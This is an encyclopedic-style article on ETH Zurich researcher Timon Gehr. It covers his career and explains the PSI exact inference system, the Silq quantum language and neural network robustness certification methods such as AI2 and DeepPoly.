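# Timon Gehr: career, programming-language research and neural network certification at ETH Zurich

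## Education, doctorate and posts at ETH Zurich

Timon Gehr is a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, where he works in the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab, led by Martin Vechev. His background is in programming-language research, the study of how to define what programs mean and prove facts about them. With colleagues in the lab, he applied this research to develop PSI, a system that computes the exact probability distribution described by a program that draws random numbers; Silq, a programming language for quantum computers; and AI2, a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot change a neural network's answer. He also takes part in the open-source development of D, a general-purpose systems programming language.

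### Degrees, thesis and posts

Gehr took all three of his degrees in computer science at ETH Zurich. According to his page at the SRI Lab, he studied for his bachelor's degree from September 2010 to August 2013, his master's from September 2013 to March 2015, and his doctorate from November 2015 to February 2022. His entry in dblp, a public computer science bibliography, lists his dissertation as *Symbolic Methods for Machine Intelligence*. Symbolic methods work on formulas rather than individual numbers. The word "symbolic" also appears in the title of his first paper on probabilistic programs, *PSI: Exact Symbolic Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, from six years earlier.

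Gehr stayed in the SRI Lab after his doctorate, under more than one job title. The lab called him a postdoctoral researcher when it announced a prize for his dissertation. He is an "established researcher" on his own page and "now Senior Scientist at SRI Lab" on the lab's *Current Thesis Students and Interns* page, which also lists former doctoral students and postdocs. Neither page is dated. Senior Scientist is probably the later post, since the lab's page listed it in March 2026 and the newest paper on Gehr's own page is from 2024, but the order is a guess.

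Only three of the nineteen people on the list still have a post in the lab. Most of the others went to companies, several of which they founded, or to other universities. Gagandeep Singh, who wrote several of the neural network papers with Gehr, became an assistant professor at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign.

ETH awarded Gehr its medal for outstanding theses twice, in 2015 for the master's thesis and in 2022 for the dissertation. The university limits the medal to 2.5% of master's theses and 8% of doctoral theses in each field. Four of the nineteen former members of Vechev's group hold the doctoral medal. In 2019 Gehr won an IBM PhD Fellowship, one of sixteen awarded worldwide according to the lab.

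In 2010, the year he began his studies, he won gold medals at the Swiss olympiads in informatics and physics, qualified for the international olympiad in both subjects and earned an honourable mention in physics. As a student, he won medals at the Helvetic Coding Contest in five different years between 2011 and 2017. He also coached ETH teams for the International Collegiate Programming Contest, in which small university teams solve algorithmic problems against the clock. His teams won gold at the regional contest for south-western Europe in the 2015–2016 season, then silver and bronze in 2019–2020. At the World Finals they earned an honourable mention in 2016 and honours in the 2020 edition, which his page lists under 2021. These contests are only loosely related to his research, in which each system took years.

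### The SRI Lab and Martin Vechev

Vechev took his doctorate at Cambridge and worked at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in New York from 2007 to 2011, according to *Prof. Martin Vechev* from INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria that he helped to found. The group was still called the Software Reliability Lab when Gehr began his doctorate. In a conference profile from that time, SPLASH 2015's *Martin Vechev*, Vechev listed his interests as program analysis, program synthesis (having a computer write a program from a description of what it should do), machine learning applied to programming languages, and concurrency.

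The ETH Board (2022), which appoints ETH's professors, made Vechev a full professor in March 2022, a few weeks after Gehr finished his doctorate. Its list of Vechev's main fields had changed from seven years earlier and now named "Big Code" (learning from large collections of existing programs), certified machine learning and programming languages for quantum computers. Gehr contributed to research in the last two.

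The SRI Lab's focus has since shifted again. In 2026 the lab describes it as reliable, secure and trustworthy machine learning "with emphasis on large language models". It studies the models' security, privacy and evaluation, and their use in mathematics and coding. Robustness certification and quantum computing appear near the end of its list of topics. The group's work has led to six companies, including LatticeFlow, which works on robust machine learning, and ChainSecurity, a security verification firm that has since changed owners.

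Vechev, who heads the group, also co-authored every paper in Gehr's dblp entry, twenty-one in conferences and journals between 2015 and 2024. Vechev is listed last on all but one of them, a position that computer scientists often reserve for the senior researcher. Gehr is listed first on five, and only the dissertation is under his name alone. Author order is weak evidence of who had which idea, so nearly all of Gehr's published work is most safely described as joint, with Gehr as a leading author on PSI and AI2 and one of several contributors to much of the rest.

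### The research by year

Gehr published his first paper, with Dimitar Dimitrov and Vechev, in 2015, the year of his master's thesis. It was about learning when two operations on a data structure commute, meaning that a program can swap their order without changing the result. This is a classic question about ordinary software, and the paper did not deal with neural networks.

Gehr then worked on probabilistic programs, which draw random values and can condition on observations, and so describe probability distributions. He published PSI with Sasa Misailovic and Vechev in 2016, and a paper on enforcing privacy with probabilistic reasoning followed in 2017.

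Gehr published eight conference papers in 2018, more than in any other year. Three continued his work on probabilistic programs, including one that applied it to computer networks through a system named Bayonet. Another presented a way to search for violations of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person. The other four, including AI2, were about neural networks, as were all four of his 2019 papers. He returned to probabilistic programs in 2020 with λPSI, an extension of PSI to programs that treat functions as values, and with a paper on verifying network configurations that won the best student paper award at SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks.

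The quantum language Silq also appeared in 2020. In ETH Zurich's announcement, *Release of Silq*, the team wrote that it had spent almost two years on the language, which puts the start around 2018. Silq grew out of the same interest in program analysis as the rest of the work. Benjamin Bichsel, Maximilian Baader, Gehr and Vechev originally set out to analyse quantum algorithms, but found that in existing quantum languages they had to describe an algorithm in terms of operations on individual qubits, the units of quantum information. They decided to fix that problem first.

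Gehr then published one paper on neural networks in 2021 and another in 2022. Gehr's publications since then have been on quantum programs and on machine learning for mathematics. The most recent, listed in dblp's *Martin T. Vechev*, is a 2025 paper on qblaze, a quantum computer simulator.

### Semantics, static analysis and soundness

All of these projects rely on a small set of ideas from programming-language research, the first of which is semantics. The syntax of a language determines which strings of symbols count as programs, and its semantics defines mathematically what each program means. The meaning of an ordinary program can be a function from the state of memory before the run to the state after it. For example, the instruction "add 1 to x" takes a state in which x is 4 to one in which x is 5. Two runs of a probabilistic program from the same starting state can end differently,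 so its meaning is a function from a starting state to a probability distribution over final states.

*Fine-grained Semantics for Probabilistic Programs*, a 2018 paper by Bichsel, Gehr and Vechev, defines what a probabilistic program means in cases such as conditioning on an impossible event or never stopping. Conditioning normally removes the outcomes that don't meet the condition and divides the probability of each remaining outcome by their total. For example, if a program tosses two fair coins, each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4. Conditioning on at least one head removes the outcome with two tails and leaves a total of 3/4, so the probability of two heads becomes (1/4) ÷ (3/4) = 1/3. If the condition can never be met, the total is zero and the division has no result, so the language's designers have to decide what the program means. Programs that never stop raise a similar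 difficulty.

There are two ways to compute the 1/3. One is to run the program many times and count. Among 10,000 runs that meet the condition, the share with two heads will be close to 0.333, with a standard error of √((1/3 × 2/3) / 10,000), or about 0.005. Cutting that error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs. If an event has a probability of one in a billion, 10,000 runs will almost certainly produce no instance, and the estimate will be zero. The other way is exact inference, which computes the distribution as a formula, without sampling or approximation. It returns 1/3, and it can also compute the one-in-a-billion probability exactly.

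Exact inference can require too much computation. Thirty coin tosses have more than a billion possible outcomes, and a program with continuous random values can lead to integrals that have no simple formula. Most systems for probabilistic programs therefore compute approximate answers, often with no guarantee about the size of the error. When Gehr and his colleagues began work on PSI, it was an open question whether exact inference was practical for realistic programs.

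Static analysis is the study of a program without running it. The most familiar kind is a type checker, which rejects a program that tries to add a number to a piece of text. Silq's type checker is more demanding. On a quantum computer, discarding a temporary value can disturb values that the program still needs, so Silq's type checker looks for places where this could happen and reports an error before the program runs.

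Other analyses work out which values a program can produce. Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1, and a program computes y = 2x + 1 and then z = y − x. No one can try all the infinitely many values of x, but an analysis can carry whole intervals through the program. If x is in [0, 1], then y is in [1, 3], and subtracting the interval for x from the interval for y puts z in [0, 3]. This proves that z is never negative, whichever value x takes. Running a program on descriptions of whole sets of values in this way is called abstract interpretation.

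The analysis has also lost precision. Since y − x is the same as x + 1, the true range of z is [1, 2]. The interval [0, 3] is too wide because the calculation did not account for y's dependence on x. As a result, the analysis cannot prove that z is at least 1, though this is true. However, it can never prove something false, such as that z stays below 1.5, and an analysis with this property is called sound. When a sound analysis fails to prove a property, the property may be false or the analysis may be too coarse. Some of this coarseness is unavoidable, because no algorithm can correctly decide any non-trivial question about the behaviour of every possible program, according to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Designers of sound analyses therefore compete on precision and speed, and much of Gehr's work on neural networks consists of finding set descriptions that are more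 precise than intervals but still fast to compute.

Neural networks are a natural target for sound analysis because testing covers so few of their possible inputs. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels. If each pixel could take only two values, slightly darker or slightly lighter than in the original, the image would still have 2^784 variants, a number with 237 digits. Testing a few million of them can find errors but cannot rule them out. A sound analysis can treat all the variants as one set and, if it succeeds, prove that the network gives them all the same label. In *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) call abstract interpretation the most popular framework for analysing realistic networks efficiently. Their assessment is hardly neutral, since Singh and his co-author Misailovic both came through Vechev's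 lab and helped to develop such methods.

This kind of proof has its own limits. It applies to a mathematical model of the network, but a computer rounds its numbers, so an analysis that ignores rounding can be sound for the model and wrong about the network as it runs. The proof also covers only the changes specified in its statement. Rotating an image by a few degrees can change many pixels by much more than a bound on small brightness changes allows, so rotation needs a separate proof.

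## PSI and Silq: two programming languages and how they were tested

PSI and Silq automate work that programmers otherwise do by hand. PSI solves the integrals behind a probabilistic program, and Silq cleans up the temporary values in a quantum one. According to Bichsel's doctoral thesis from the same lab, *High-Level Quantum Programming* (2023), the team started Silq's implementation from a copy of PSI's and based its type checker on PSI's. In the acknowledgements, Bichsel credits Gehr with creating Silq's implementation.

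### How PSI computes a distribution

PSI processes a program one statement at a time, updating a formula for the joint probability density of the variables so far. The integral of a density over a range is the probability that the values fall in that range. In *Psi*, Gehr, Misailovic and Vechev (2016) built these formulas from a small set of parts. One is a condition in square brackets, which equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. Another is the Dirac delta, which concentrates probability at a single point, so one formula can cover both discrete variables, such as coin tosses, and continuous ones.

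Suppose a program draws x and y independently and uniformly from [0, 1], observes that x + y > 1, and queries the probability that x > 1/2. Drawing x gives the formula [0 ≤ x]·[x ≤ 1], and drawing y multiplies it by [0 ≤ y]·[y ≤ 1]. The observation multiplies it by [x + y > 1]. The formula now equals 1 on the triangle forming the upper right half of the unit square, and 0 elsewhere.

The program no longer uses y, so PSI integrates it out. The brackets restrict y to values above both 0 and 1 − x, and at most 1. When x is between 0 and 1, the higher lower limit is 1 − x, so the integral is 1 − (1 − x) = x. This leaves x·[0 ≤ x]·[x ≤ 1], whose integral over all x is 1/2, the probability of the observation. The integral over the part above x = 1/2 is (1 − 1/4)/2 = 3/8. PSI divides only at the end, giving (3/8) ÷ (1/2) = 3/4.

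At an if-statement, PSI makes two copies of the formula, conditions one on the test being true and the other on it being false, and adds the results after analysing both branches. It unrolls loops, so each loop needs a fixed maximum number of iterations. Copying and unrolling could quickly make the formula unmanageable, so PSI simplifies it after every statement. In one example from the paper, integrating out the local variables after the first iteration of a loop cut the formula from 22 terms to 6. If PSI cannot solve an integral, it leaves the integral in the answer, which is then exact but often too complicated to use.

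The online guide, *PSI Solver*, includes a program with both kinds of variable. A coin's probability p of landing heads is uniform between 0 and 1, and three flips land heads, tails and heads. Given those flips, PSI returns the density 12p²(1 − p) for p between 0 and 1.

### The 2016 tests

Gehr and colleagues tested PSI on 21 programs that came with two approximate inference systems, R2 and Infer.NET. They compared PSI with the general computer algebra systems Mathematica and Maple, and with Hakaru, a probabilistic language that uses Maple to simplify its formulas. Each tool had ten minutes per program, and the researchers compared the answers by hand.

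PSI finished most programs in under a second and the slowest, which recognises handwritten digits, in 37 seconds. It left unsolved integrals in two of its 21 answers. Mathematica and Maple ran out of time or returned unsimplified formulas on several programs, and PSI could not translate five others into a form they accept. Maple also crashed on two programs, and its answers for four others differed from those of the other tools. For one of these four, a program about coins, it simplified the density to 0 everywhere, which cannot be right. Hakaru and PSI gave different answers for a clinical trial program, and a simulation in R2 gave a result much closer to PSI's.

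PSI produced correct, compact formulas for more programs than any rival. However, the comparison with Mathematica and Maple somewhat favoured PSI, since both had to simplify formulas that PSI had generated automatically. According to the paper, a hand-written encoding might suit those two systems better. The team also had to shorten several datasets that were too large for any of the exact tools, so the tests only partly showed whether exact inference is practical for realistic programs.

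The approximate systems were sometimes much faster than PSI. Infer.NET was 5 to 200 times faster, and it produced the same distributions as PSI on three of five programs, with small errors on the other two. R2 estimated the probability of a burglary at 0.0036 when the exact value was 0.00299, an error of 20%. An error of that size is probably acceptable in a recommendation system, but it may not be in a proof that a failure is rare enough.

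### λPSI and other uses

In *λPSI* (2020), Gehr, Steffen and Vechev combined functions as values with nested inference, in which one program computes another's distribution and uses it in its own calculation. Nested inference is useful for modelling an agent that decides what to do by predicting another agent's choice. It also helps compute quantities from information theory, such as entropy, which depend on a whole distribution rather than on a single value drawn from it. λPSI was the first system to do exact inference for such programs with discrete, continuous and mixed variables.

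*Bayonet* (Gehr, Misailovic and colleagues, 2018) translated descriptions of computer networks into PSI programs. In its main example, one computer sends three packets to another through three switches, and each queue holds only two packets. The probability of losing at least one packet is about 0.449 if the two routes have equal costs, 0.452 if the direct route has the lower cost and 0.479 if the indirect one does. PSI can keep the costs as symbols, so a single analysis gives all three results and shows the operator that equal costs make packet loss least likely. Bayonet handled networks of up to 30 nodes and could switch to approximate inference for larger ones. The 2017 privacy paper calculated how much a program's output would change an observer's beliefs about a secret, and limited what the program could reveal. The 2020 paper on network configurations calculated the probability that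 a network still meets a requirement when links fail at random.

### Faster systems for narrower languages

The main criticism of PSI is that its running time can grow exponentially, since each if-statement can double the number of cases in the formula. *SPPL* (Saad, Rinard and Mansinghka, 2020) presents a more restricted language that avoids much of this growth. The language builds distributions from sums and products of simpler ones and stores repeated parts only once. For a chain of random steps, a naive formula grows exponentially with the number of steps, while SPPL's representation grows linearly.

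Saad and colleagues measured both systems on the same laptop. The times below are totals for ten datasets per program:

| Program | SPPL | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition | 84 s | 244 s |
| Clinical trial | 31 s | 1,073 s |
| Markov switching, 3 steps | 0.5 s | 1,829 s |
| Student interviews, smaller model | 13.5 s | no usable answer |
| Student interviews, larger model | 75 s | ran out of memory (over 64 GB) |

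Part of the gap comes from using ten datasets, since SPPL translates a program once and reuses the result, while PSI starts again for each dataset. With one dataset, SPPL's advantage on digit recognition would fall from about threefold to less than twofold. On Markov switching it would still be more than a thousandfold, so reuse explains little of the difference there. PSI's running time was also unpredictable, ranging from 2.75 to 470 seconds per clinical-trial dataset depending on the numbers in the data. On another program, which transformed a random variable in several steps, PSI reported an error in its own answer for all five datasets.

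SPPL was designed for programs like these, and it can express only 14 of PSI's original 21. A condition in SPPL cannot combine several continuous variables in one calculation, so SPPL cannot express x + y > 1, the observation in the worked example above. It also cannot express many models with unknown continuous parameters, such as a regression with uncertain coefficients. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that PSI can solve many problems that SPPL cannot express.

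Dice, another exact system, supports only discrete variables, and it cannot directly handle a distribution with infinitely many possible values, such as the number of coin tosses before the first head. It reduces inference to weighted model counting, which adds up the weights of all the ways to make a logical formula true. PSI instead manipulates densities, according to *Weighted Automata for Exact Inference in Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (2025). For a version of the digit program, Wizwand's benchmark page *Exact Bayesian Inference on PSI digitRecognition (F) (test)* lists times from 2023 of 146 seconds for PSI and 2.7 seconds for Dice in exact arithmetic. Saad and colleagues' figures for PSI on digit recognition work out to 24 seconds per dataset, so timings from different set-ups are not interchangeable. PSI's website, *Exact Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, describes the version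 submitted with the 2016 paper as out of date and significantly worse than the current one.

PSI was still a standard point of comparison almost a decade after its release. *Multi-Language Probabilistic Programming* (2025) used PSI as its baseline for exact inference and called it "best-in-class" for programs with both discrete and continuous variables.

The newest rival, SLICE, turns continuous programs into discrete ones without changing the probabilities. *Type-Directed Discretization of Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (Wu, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that draws x from a bell curve and compares it only with 0.1, 0.8 and 2. The result depends only on which of four intervals x falls in, so SLICE replaces the draw with a choice among those intervals, with probabilities of about 0.540, 0.248, 0.189 and 0.023. A discrete system such as Dice can then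 do the inference. Wu and colleagues found SLICE competitive with the leading exact systems on programs that allow a direct comparison. SLICE can also handle some programs with unbounded recursion, which PSI cannot.

However, SLICE has no arithmetic and can compare a continuous value only with constants. PSI's online guide includes a program that draws two values from a bell curve and returns the larger. PSI prints a formula for the result, but SLICE cannot handle a program that compares two unknown values. The newer systems are usually the better choice for programs that fit their restrictions, while PSI remains useful for programs that combine continuous variables.

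### Why a quantum program cannot simply discard a value

Silq deals with a problem that ordinary programs don't have. A qubit's state assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each of the values 0 and 1, and the squared size of an amplitude is the probability of measuring that value. In an equal superposition, written (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, both amplitudes are 1/√2. The Hadamard gate, a basic quantum operation, turns |0⟩ into this superposition and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. If a program applies the gate to the equal superposition, the |1⟩ terms cancel and leave |0⟩, so a measurement always gives 0.

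Suppose the program first copies the qubit's value into a temporary qubit. The pair is then in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, so the two values always agree. Discarding the temporary qubit affects the first qubit in the same way as measuring the temporary one, and leaves the first qubit in |0⟩ half the time and |1⟩ the other half. The program has only read the first qubit, but nothing is left to cancel when it applies the Hadamard gate. A measurement then gives 0 or 1 with equal chance, whereas without the temporary qubit the result was certain.

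Uncomputation prevents this by repeating the copying operation, which flips the temporary qubit back to 0 wherever the first qubit is 1. The state becomes (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2. The temporary qubit is now 0 in both terms, so the program can discard it safely, and the Hadamard gate again leads to 0 with certainty. Keeping the temporary qubit until the end of the program would not have helped because, as Bichsel explains, that is equivalent to measuring it right after its last use.

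Grover's algorithm finds one correct answer among 2ⁿ candidates much faster than trying them one by one. Bichsel shows that if a program discards the result of testing a candidate without uncomputing it, the algorithm's chance of success drops to 1 in 2ⁿ, the same as a random guess.

### How Silq makes uncomputation automatic

In most earlier languages, programmers had to write the uncomputation themselves or at least mark where it should happen. To compute "a or b or c" in Q#, Microsoft's quantum language, a programmer reserves a temporary qubit, stores "a or b" in it, combines it with c, and then reverses the first operation. In Silq the same calculation is `d := a || b || c`, and the language creates and uncomputes the temporary value automatically.

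*Silq* (Bichsel, Baader and colleagues, 2020) made this safe with a type system that relies mainly on two annotations. `const` marks an argument that a function leaves unchanged. `qfree` marks an operation that a classical function can describe, meaning that it maps each definite value to a definite value and creates no new superposition. Flipping a qubit between 0 and 1 is `qfree`, but applying the Hadamard gate is not. Running a `qfree` function backwards resets a temporary value it computed, provided the variables it used are still unchanged. Silq therefore allows a program to drop a temporary value only if a `qfree` function computed it and those variables are unchanged. A `lifted` function is one that is `qfree` and leaves all its arguments unchanged.

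Silq's type checker rejects a program that branches on the result of a Hadamard gate, because Silq could not uncompute that result afterwards. It also rejects a program that branches on a flipped qubit if flipping used up the original. The programmer can fix the second error by marking the qubit `const`, which makes Silq flip a duplicate instead.

Another annotation, `mfree`, marks functions that make no measurements, so a program can reverse them or run them in one branch of a superposition. An exclamation mark identifies a classical value, which the program can copy and discard freely. Silq does not check that the inputs are valid when a programmer explicitly reverses a function, so the programmer must ensure this.

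### The comparison with Q# and Quipper

Bichsel and colleagues reported that Silq programs were on average 46% shorter than equivalent programs in Q# and 38% shorter than those in Quipper, an older quantum language. They also reported that the Silq programs used half as many quantum primitives, the built-in quantum operations that a programmer has to know.

The figure for Q# comes from 28 tasks in two Microsoft coding contests. The Silq team solved each task in Silq and compared the code with the reference solutions by Q#'s designers, leaving out blank lines, comments and imports. The Silq solutions took 267 lines and used 10 different primitives, while the Q# solutions took 493 lines and used 22. Silq's code was 61% shorter for the 2018 contest but only 31% shorter for the 2019 one. It was 59% shorter overall than the average of the top ten contestants, but contestants write under time pressure,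 so the reference solutions are the fairer comparison.

There is much less evidence for the comparison with Quipper. The 38% figure comes from a single algorithm, which finds triangles in a graph and took 236 lines in Silq and 378 in Quipper.

Shorter programs are probably easier to read when the missing lines are routine uncomputation, but the comparison did not measure reading, learning or mistakes. Silq's designers also wrote the Silq versions themselves. Bichsel suggests a thorough usability study as future work. Line counts also don't measure the operations and qubits a program needs on a real machine, and automatic uncomputation still uses both. Gehr later co-authored a 2024 method for generating efficient uncomputation. Silq had a simulator, but three years after the paper a full compiler was still under development.

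### Objections to the type system

In *Qurts*, Hirata and Heunen (2024) credit Silq with the first attempt at a type system for automatic uncomputation, but find its treatment of assignments puzzling. Programmers expect that naming an intermediate result will not affect whether a program is valid. In one of their examples, Silq rejects a program that stores `f(p)` in a variable `t` and branches on `t`, but accepts it if `f(p)` is written directly in the condition. In another, where `f` uses up its argument, Silq accepts the version with `t` and rejects the direct one.

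The proofs about Silq don't settle this because they cover only Silq-Core, a smaller version of the language that leaves out assignments, which is where the odd behaviour arises. They show that a quantum computer can physically carry out every program Silq-Core's type checker accepts. The odd behaviour makes Silq harder to predict than the formal account suggests, but it isn't evidence that Silq accepts unsafe programs.

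Hirata and Heunen also object that `qfree` describes a whole function. If a function returns two qubits and only one of them is safe to uncompute, Silq cannot express the difference. They cite a related 2021 discussion between Marco Lewis and Gehr on Silq's public issue tracker. Their own language, Qurts, uses lifetimes, an idea from the programming language Rust, to mark the period during which a program may safely drop each qubit. This is more precise than Silq's annotations, but Hirata and Heunen had not yet built a compiler for Qurts, so they could not test it on a set of programs as the Silq team had.

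## Certifying neural networks: methods, experiments and collaborators

In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) treated a trained neural network as a program and analysed it by abstract interpretation. They did this because even very accurate networks misclassify adversarial examples, inputs changed only slightly, and networks were increasingly used in self-driving cars and aircraft collision avoidance. Existing proof tools translated a whole network into a logical formula and passed it to a constraint solver, which took too long for large networks. No sound tool could yet handle convolutional networks, one of the most common designs for recognising images.

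Researchers had been developing abstract interpretation since the 1970s, and its numerical methods suit neural networks, which consist mostly of arithmetic. Other researchers had already proved ordinary programs robust, but those programs were small and were hard to analyze because of their loops and array operations. Gehr and colleagues compare a network to a circuit, which has no loops or array operations but can be enormous. Unlike PSI, AI2 computes approximate answers so that it can handle networks of that size, but it remains sound. The team wrote AI2 in the D programming language.

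### How AI2 carries a set through a network

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to prove that a network still recognises an 8 after any brightening of its 84 brightest pixels. AI2 describes all the brightened images as one set, carries the set through the network layer by layer, and checks that 8 has the highest score everywhere in the final set. The rule for carrying a set through a layer, called an abstract transformer, must return a set that contains every output the layer can produce from the original set, and may contain others.

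The shape of the set can determine whether a proof succeeds. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, and a network gives label A the score x + 1 and label B the score x. Label A always wins by exactly 1. Intervals do not record that both scores depend on the same x, so they bound the difference only by [−1, 3], which is too loose to prove that A wins.

A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus weighted noise terms, and different values can share a term. Here x is ε, a noise term between −1 and 1. The scores are 1 + ε and ε. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the noise and leaves 1, which proves the label.

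Zonotopes are exact for steps that only multiply by fixed weights and add. They lose precision at ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. AI2 cuts the set in two at zero, applies the right case to each part, and encloses both results in a new zonotope. DeepZ, the system that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, built later that year, uses a direct formula instead. If the input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, DeepZ replaces ReLU(x) by

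λx + μ ± μ, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −lu/(2(u − l)).

For x in [−1, 1], λ is 0.5 and μ is 0.25, so the result is 0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25. Its lower bound at x = −1 is −0.5, although ReLU never returns anything below 0. If label A's score were ReLU(x) and label B's were fixed at −0.25, A would always score higher, but DeepZ's formula alone could not prove it. An interval would give the correct range, [0, 1], but would not record how the output depends on x. These errors build up across the layers of a deep network.

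AI2 can also use polyhedra, which fit more tightly than zonotopes. In an example with four points, the smallest box around them contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, the zonotope seven and the polyhedron five. However, analysis with polyhedra took several days on the smallest networks tested. As a compromise, AI2 can keep up to a fixed number of zonotopes, such as 64, instead of merging them into one.

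### AI2's experiments

Gehr and colleagues took ten images each from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They tried six amounts of brightening on each image, from 0.001 to 0.085 on a scale where 1 is full brightness. At 0.085, every pixel with a brightness of at least 0.915 could take any higher value, independently of the other pixels. This gave 60 statements to prove for each network.

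AI2 handled a convolutional network with 53,000 neurons. It took at most a minute and a half to check each statement on the MNIST convolutional network and at most an hour on the CIFAR-10 one. On the MNIST network, AI2 proved 80% of the statements with zonotopes at brightenings of 0.025 and 0.045, but none with intervals at 0.025 or more. On a simpler MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, it proved 43 of the 60 statements with zonotopes and 11 with intervals.

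The main competing tool was Reluplex, which is solver-based and did not support convolutional networks. Reluplex is complete: with enough time, it either proves a statement or finds a counterexample. The two tools proved roughly the same statements on networks of up to 600 neurons. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, with an hour per statement, AI2 proved 57 of 60 statements using sets of 64 zonotopes, and Reluplex proved 3. On the nine-layer network, Reluplex proved none but disproved some, which AI2 cannot do.

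These results show a large gain in scale, but for a narrow kind of change. The brightening leaves darker pixels unchanged, and most of an MNIST image is black. There were also only ten images at each brightness level, so each image accounts for ten percentage points of a result.

The team also used AI2 to compare three ways of training networks to resist a standard attack, which moves an image in the direction most likely to cause an error. For 20 images, they measured how far in that direction AI2 could prove that the label stayed the same. The average was 0.026 for the undefended network, 0.031 and 0.042 for two of the defences, and 0.209 for the third, which trains on examples from a stronger, multi-step version of the attack. Each proof covers only one direction, so a different attack could still succeed.

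### DiffAI, DeepZ, DeepPoly and linear programming

DiffAI (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) used abstract interpretation to train neural networks. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on individual examples. DiffAI passes the whole neighbourhood of each example through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce the worst error that the resulting set allows. This makes the network more robust and easier to certify.

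DeepZ's best-known result depends on the team having trained the network with DiffAI. DeepZ certified 97% of the images it tested on that network, which had 88,500 hidden units, when every pixel could change by up to 0.1. This took 133 seconds on average. DeepZ also handled activation functions other than ReLU, and its proofs accounted for rounding in computer arithmetic.

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which replaced zonotopes with a shape designed for networks. It gives each neuron a numerical range, plus one lower and one upper bound written as formulas in terms of earlier neurons. For ReLU with input x in [−1, 1], the bounds are 0 and 0.5x + 0.5, so the approximation no longer includes negative outputs, which ReLU cannot produce.

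The formulas also track how neurons depend on one another. In an example based on the paper's, a network takes two inputs between −1 and 1, computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, applies ReLU to each and adds the results. Each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, so intervals bound the total by 4. DeepPoly uses half of each ReLU's input plus 1 as an upper bound on its output. Adding the two bounds cancels x₂ and leaves x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The true maximum is 2, so DeepPoly's error is half that of the interval bound.

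Singh and colleagues also used DeepPoly to prove robustness to image rotation, which they believed was the first such proof. Enclosing all the rotated images in one set was too imprecise, so they divided the range of angles into small pieces and proved robustness for each piece separately.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, then combined DeepZ with linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value that a set of linear constraints allows. Their system, RefineZono, uses a slower version of the method that represents each ReLU exactly to tighten DeepZ's ranges in the early layers. For later layers it uses a faster approximation. The table gives the share of correctly classified MNIST images that each system certified, and the average time per image:

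| Network | Training | Change per pixel | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 layers, 1,810 neurons | ordinary | 0.015 | 12%, 3.7 s | 30%, 0.9 s | 38%, 826 s |
| Convolutional, 3,604 neurons | ordinary | 0.12 | 7%, 1.4 s | 13%, 6 s | 21%, 748 s |
| Convolutional, 34,688 neurons | DiffAI | 0.2 | 79%, 7 s | 78%, 61 s | 80%, 193 s |
| Convolutional, 88,500 neurons | DiffAI | 0.1 | 97%, 133 s | 97%, 400 s | 97%, 665 s |

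All three systems did far better on the two large networks trained with DiffAI than on the small ones with ordinary training, even though one of the DiffAI networks was tested with the largest change per pixel. Training therefore seems to matter more than size or the choice of verifier. RefineZono's extra precision let it certify eight percentage points more images than DeepPoly on the nine-layer network, but it took about 900 times as long.

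The SRI Lab's publication list includes four later papers by Gehr in this area. One 2019 paper deals with geometric changes such as rotation, and another with training and querying networks using logical rules. A 2021 paper uses generative models to certify networks, and a 2022 paper constructs regions in which every point is proven to be an adversarial example.

### The collaborators

Gagandeep Singh, now at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, wrote five papers with Gehr. He is listed first on DeepZ, DeepPoly and RefineZono, and the other two are the paper on geometric changes and the one from 2022. Matthew Mirman also wrote five with Gehr, including AI2, DeepZ, the 2021 paper on generative models, and DiffAI, on which he is listed first.

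Markus Püschel, a professor at ETH Zurich, co-authored DeepZ, DeepPoly and RefineZono. He had earlier worked with Singh and Vechev to speed up computations with polyhedra, and RefineZono uses the software library that resulted from that work.

Dana Drachsler-Cohen, now at the Technion in Israel, worked with Gehr on AI2, on the 2019 paper about logical rules, and on the search for violations of differential privacy. Petar Tsankov, who later co-founded LatticeFlow, also worked on AI2, and his four other papers with Gehr are about privacy and computer networks. Swarat Chaudhuri wrote only AI2 with Gehr, during a stay at ETH from Rice University, and later moved to the University of Texas at Austin. In 2010 and 2011 he had published work on proving that ordinary programs are robust, before a similar question arose for neural networks.

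### Certification in 2025 and 2026

The scores above are now out of date. The field's main test is an annual competition, VNN-COMP, in which the organisers run every team's verifier on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In July 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). None of those tools came from ETH Zurich.

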